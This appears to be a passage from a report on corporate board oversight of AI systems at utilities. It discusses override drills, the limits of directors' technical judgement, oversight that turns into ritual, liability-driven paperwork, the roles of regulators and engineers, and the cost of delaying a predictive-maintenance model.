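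Measuring the effect on accidents directly would take a very large study. Suppose 5% of utilities have a serious AI failure each year, and good board oversight halves that to 2.5%. Researchers would need to follow about 900 utilities with good oversight and 900 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to control for other differences between the groups, because utilities with careful boards often have more money, newer equipment and better engineers.

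Override drills would give an answer sooner, because utilities fail drills much more often than they have accidents. If 40% of utilities failed an unannounced drill under ordinary oversight and 20% failed under good oversight, about 80 utilities in each group would be enough to detect the difference. A regulator could randomly choose 80 boards to start using the five questions this year and 80 to start next year, then test all 160 utilities before the second group starts. Because the choice is random, richer utilities' tendency to have better boards would not bias the comparison. The result would measure only readiness, since a utility that passes a drill can still have an accident, but it would be far better evidence than another survey of executives.

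A single board can make a rougher check by having someone measure how long an override takes before the board starts asking questions and again a year later. A faster override might be due to a new switch or a new supervisor, but if the time hasn't improved, the board's questions probably aren't changing what happens in the control room.

### Can directors judge technical answers?

A director trained as an accountant can't tell whether 500 past cases are a fair test of a pump model, or whether an alert threshold is too loose. An engineer could confidently give a wrong answer, and the whole board might accept it. Asking could then do harm, because the minutes would record that the board had looked into the matter and was satisfied.

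Bochman replies that directors need a basic understanding of what AI can do and how it fails, rather than AI skills. They also need adequate information about how the firm uses it and confidence that someone will tell them at once when something significant happens. Much of the evidence that the five questions call for also needs no technical judgement. For example, anyone can check whether the pumps keep running after an operator switches off the AI, and time the test with a stopwatch.

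This reply works well for ownership and override but less well for monitoring. Whether a model has been tested on the right cases is a technical question, and the board needs an outside reviewer to judge it. Even an expert director depends on what management chooses to show. Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people a board oversees set the terms of the oversight. A reviewer appointed by the board helps with both problems.

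If a board adds one AI specialist, the other directors may stop asking questions about AI. Sandlin and colleagues advise against relying on a single expert for this oversight. If a utility has only one board vacancy, someone who has run a plant through an emergency may be more useful than someone who has built models, because many of the hardest questions are about the plant.

### When questions become a ritual

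Managers soon learn which answers satisfy a board. By the third year, their paper to the board may contain the same five paragraphs with new dates, and directors may approve it in a few minutes. Long lists of questions make this more likely. The Institute of Directors' checklists contain more than 90 questions, which would take a board at least three hours at two minutes each. No board will do that regularly, so management will fill in the form and directors will skim it. The institute does say boards should adapt its guidance to their own organisation.

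Shorter lists help, but even five questions can become a formality. The best protection is to ask for different evidence each time. One year a director can choose the site for the override drill, and the next year the reviewer can test the AI's login. This helps because managers can prepare a written answer in advance much more easily than they can prepare every site for a test at 3 a.m.

A board can also count how many answers turned out to be inadequate. Suppose it asks five questions about each of ten AI systems in a year, which gives it 50 answers. If each answer independently has a one in ten chance of being inadequate, the chance that all 50 are adequate is about 0.5%. A board that finds nothing wrong in 50 answers should first suspect that its questions have become too easy, though it may oversee an unusually good company.

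### Does fear of liability produce paperwork?

Directors who worry about being sued have a reason to collect documents that show they were careful, whether or not the documents make anyone safer. Managers may also write less frankly if they expect a lawyer to read their reports. Sandlin and colleagues suggest that some boards may need updates on AI every month, or even every two weeks. At a small utility, the engineer who writes those updates may be the same person who should be testing the override.

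Concern about liability affects the guides. KPMG says its principles don't set mandatory standards or minimum requirements for directors. Bochman recommends checking the directors' insurance, which is prudent, but that insurance protects the directors' savings and doesn't make the water supply safer.

Some fear of liability is useful. Blue Bell's board did not regularly discuss food safety until customers died, and a director who knows that a court may read the minutes has a reason to put safety on the agenda. The legal duty is also fairly easy to meet, so directors who understand it have little need for extensive paperwork.

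The paperwork is worthwhile when it comes from work that keeps the plant safe. Operators need the drill, and its timed record is one line long. Engineers need the log whether or not the board sees it. If a document is produced only for the board, the chair should ask what decision it has changed, and stop requesting it if nobody can name one.

### Would regulators or engineers do it better?

Engineers know the plant and can recognise an unsafe design without waiting for a quarterly board meeting. Regulators see many utilities, so they can spot a faulty product that has caused one small problem at each of ten companies. They can also compel a company to act, and they don't share in the savings from AI. Boards do have an interest in those savings, and Lee observes that many are pushing management to adopt AI faster.

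Engineers often can't overrule their managers. At Boeing, managers rejected engineers' proposal for detecting false sensor readings on the 737 MAX. Regulators can miss problems too, as the FAA did when it certified the aircraft. A regulator visits only occasionally and applies rules that may be older than the technology.

Boards are therefore a poor substitute for engineers or regulators. But a board can tell the chief executive that the company will give up £160,000 in savings until the override works. An engineer doesn't have that authority, and a regulator may not hear about the problem until after the system has started. It makes sense for engineers to design the tests, regulators to set minimum standards and share news of failures between companies, and the board to make sure that a failed test stops the project.

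This argument is weaker where the board is weak. A town council that meets once a month and includes no engineers may be better off adopting a regulator's checklist in full, if a good one exists, than designing its own oversight.

### What caution costs

Refusing or delaying an AI system can also cause harm. The hypothetical company has 200 generators, two of which fail each month, and its model catches 95% of failures in advance. If the board spends six months considering the proposal, about 11 generators will break down that the model would have caught. At £100,000 each, those breakdowns will cost £1.1 million. Using the model would have cost about £60,000 for inspecting false alarms, plus the price of the early repairs. If one of the generators supplies a hospital, the harm to patients would matter more than the money. Nobody is likely to hold an inquiry into failures that a rejected model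 would have prevented, so directors may give them too little weight.

In its principles, KPMG advises boards to consider the risk of moving too slowly, and Sandlin and colleagues warn that companies whose boards wait may fall behind. Both are concerned mainly with competition, which matters less to a local monopoly. The generator example is a better argument for speed because the harm from delay falls on customers whether or not the company has competitors.

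Financial returns from AI are less certain than the enthusiasm for it suggests. In KPMG's sector breakdown, 63% of executives in energy and natural resources said AI was delivering meaningful value, but only 4% said their organisation had reached an established return on investment. Many utilities would therefore lose less by waiting to adopt AI than a supplier's forecast implies.

Whether caution is worth the delay depends heavily on what the AI does. The generator model only warns the maintenance team, so a mistake usually means a wasted inspection. If a board requires as much evidence for it as for a chlorine controller, the delay allows breakdowns the model could have prevented, for very little gain in safety. Management could approve a system like this in weeks under the rules for low-risk AI, as long as the existing inspections continue until the model has been shown to work.

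For AI that controls equipment, waiting usually does less harm, because operators can often get much of the benefit by using its advice in the meantime. An exception would be a grid that conventional controls can no longer keep stable, where delay might cause a blackout. To help directors tell these cases apart, every proposal should include an estimate, by someone who doesn't work for the vendor, of the failures that will happen while the company waits.
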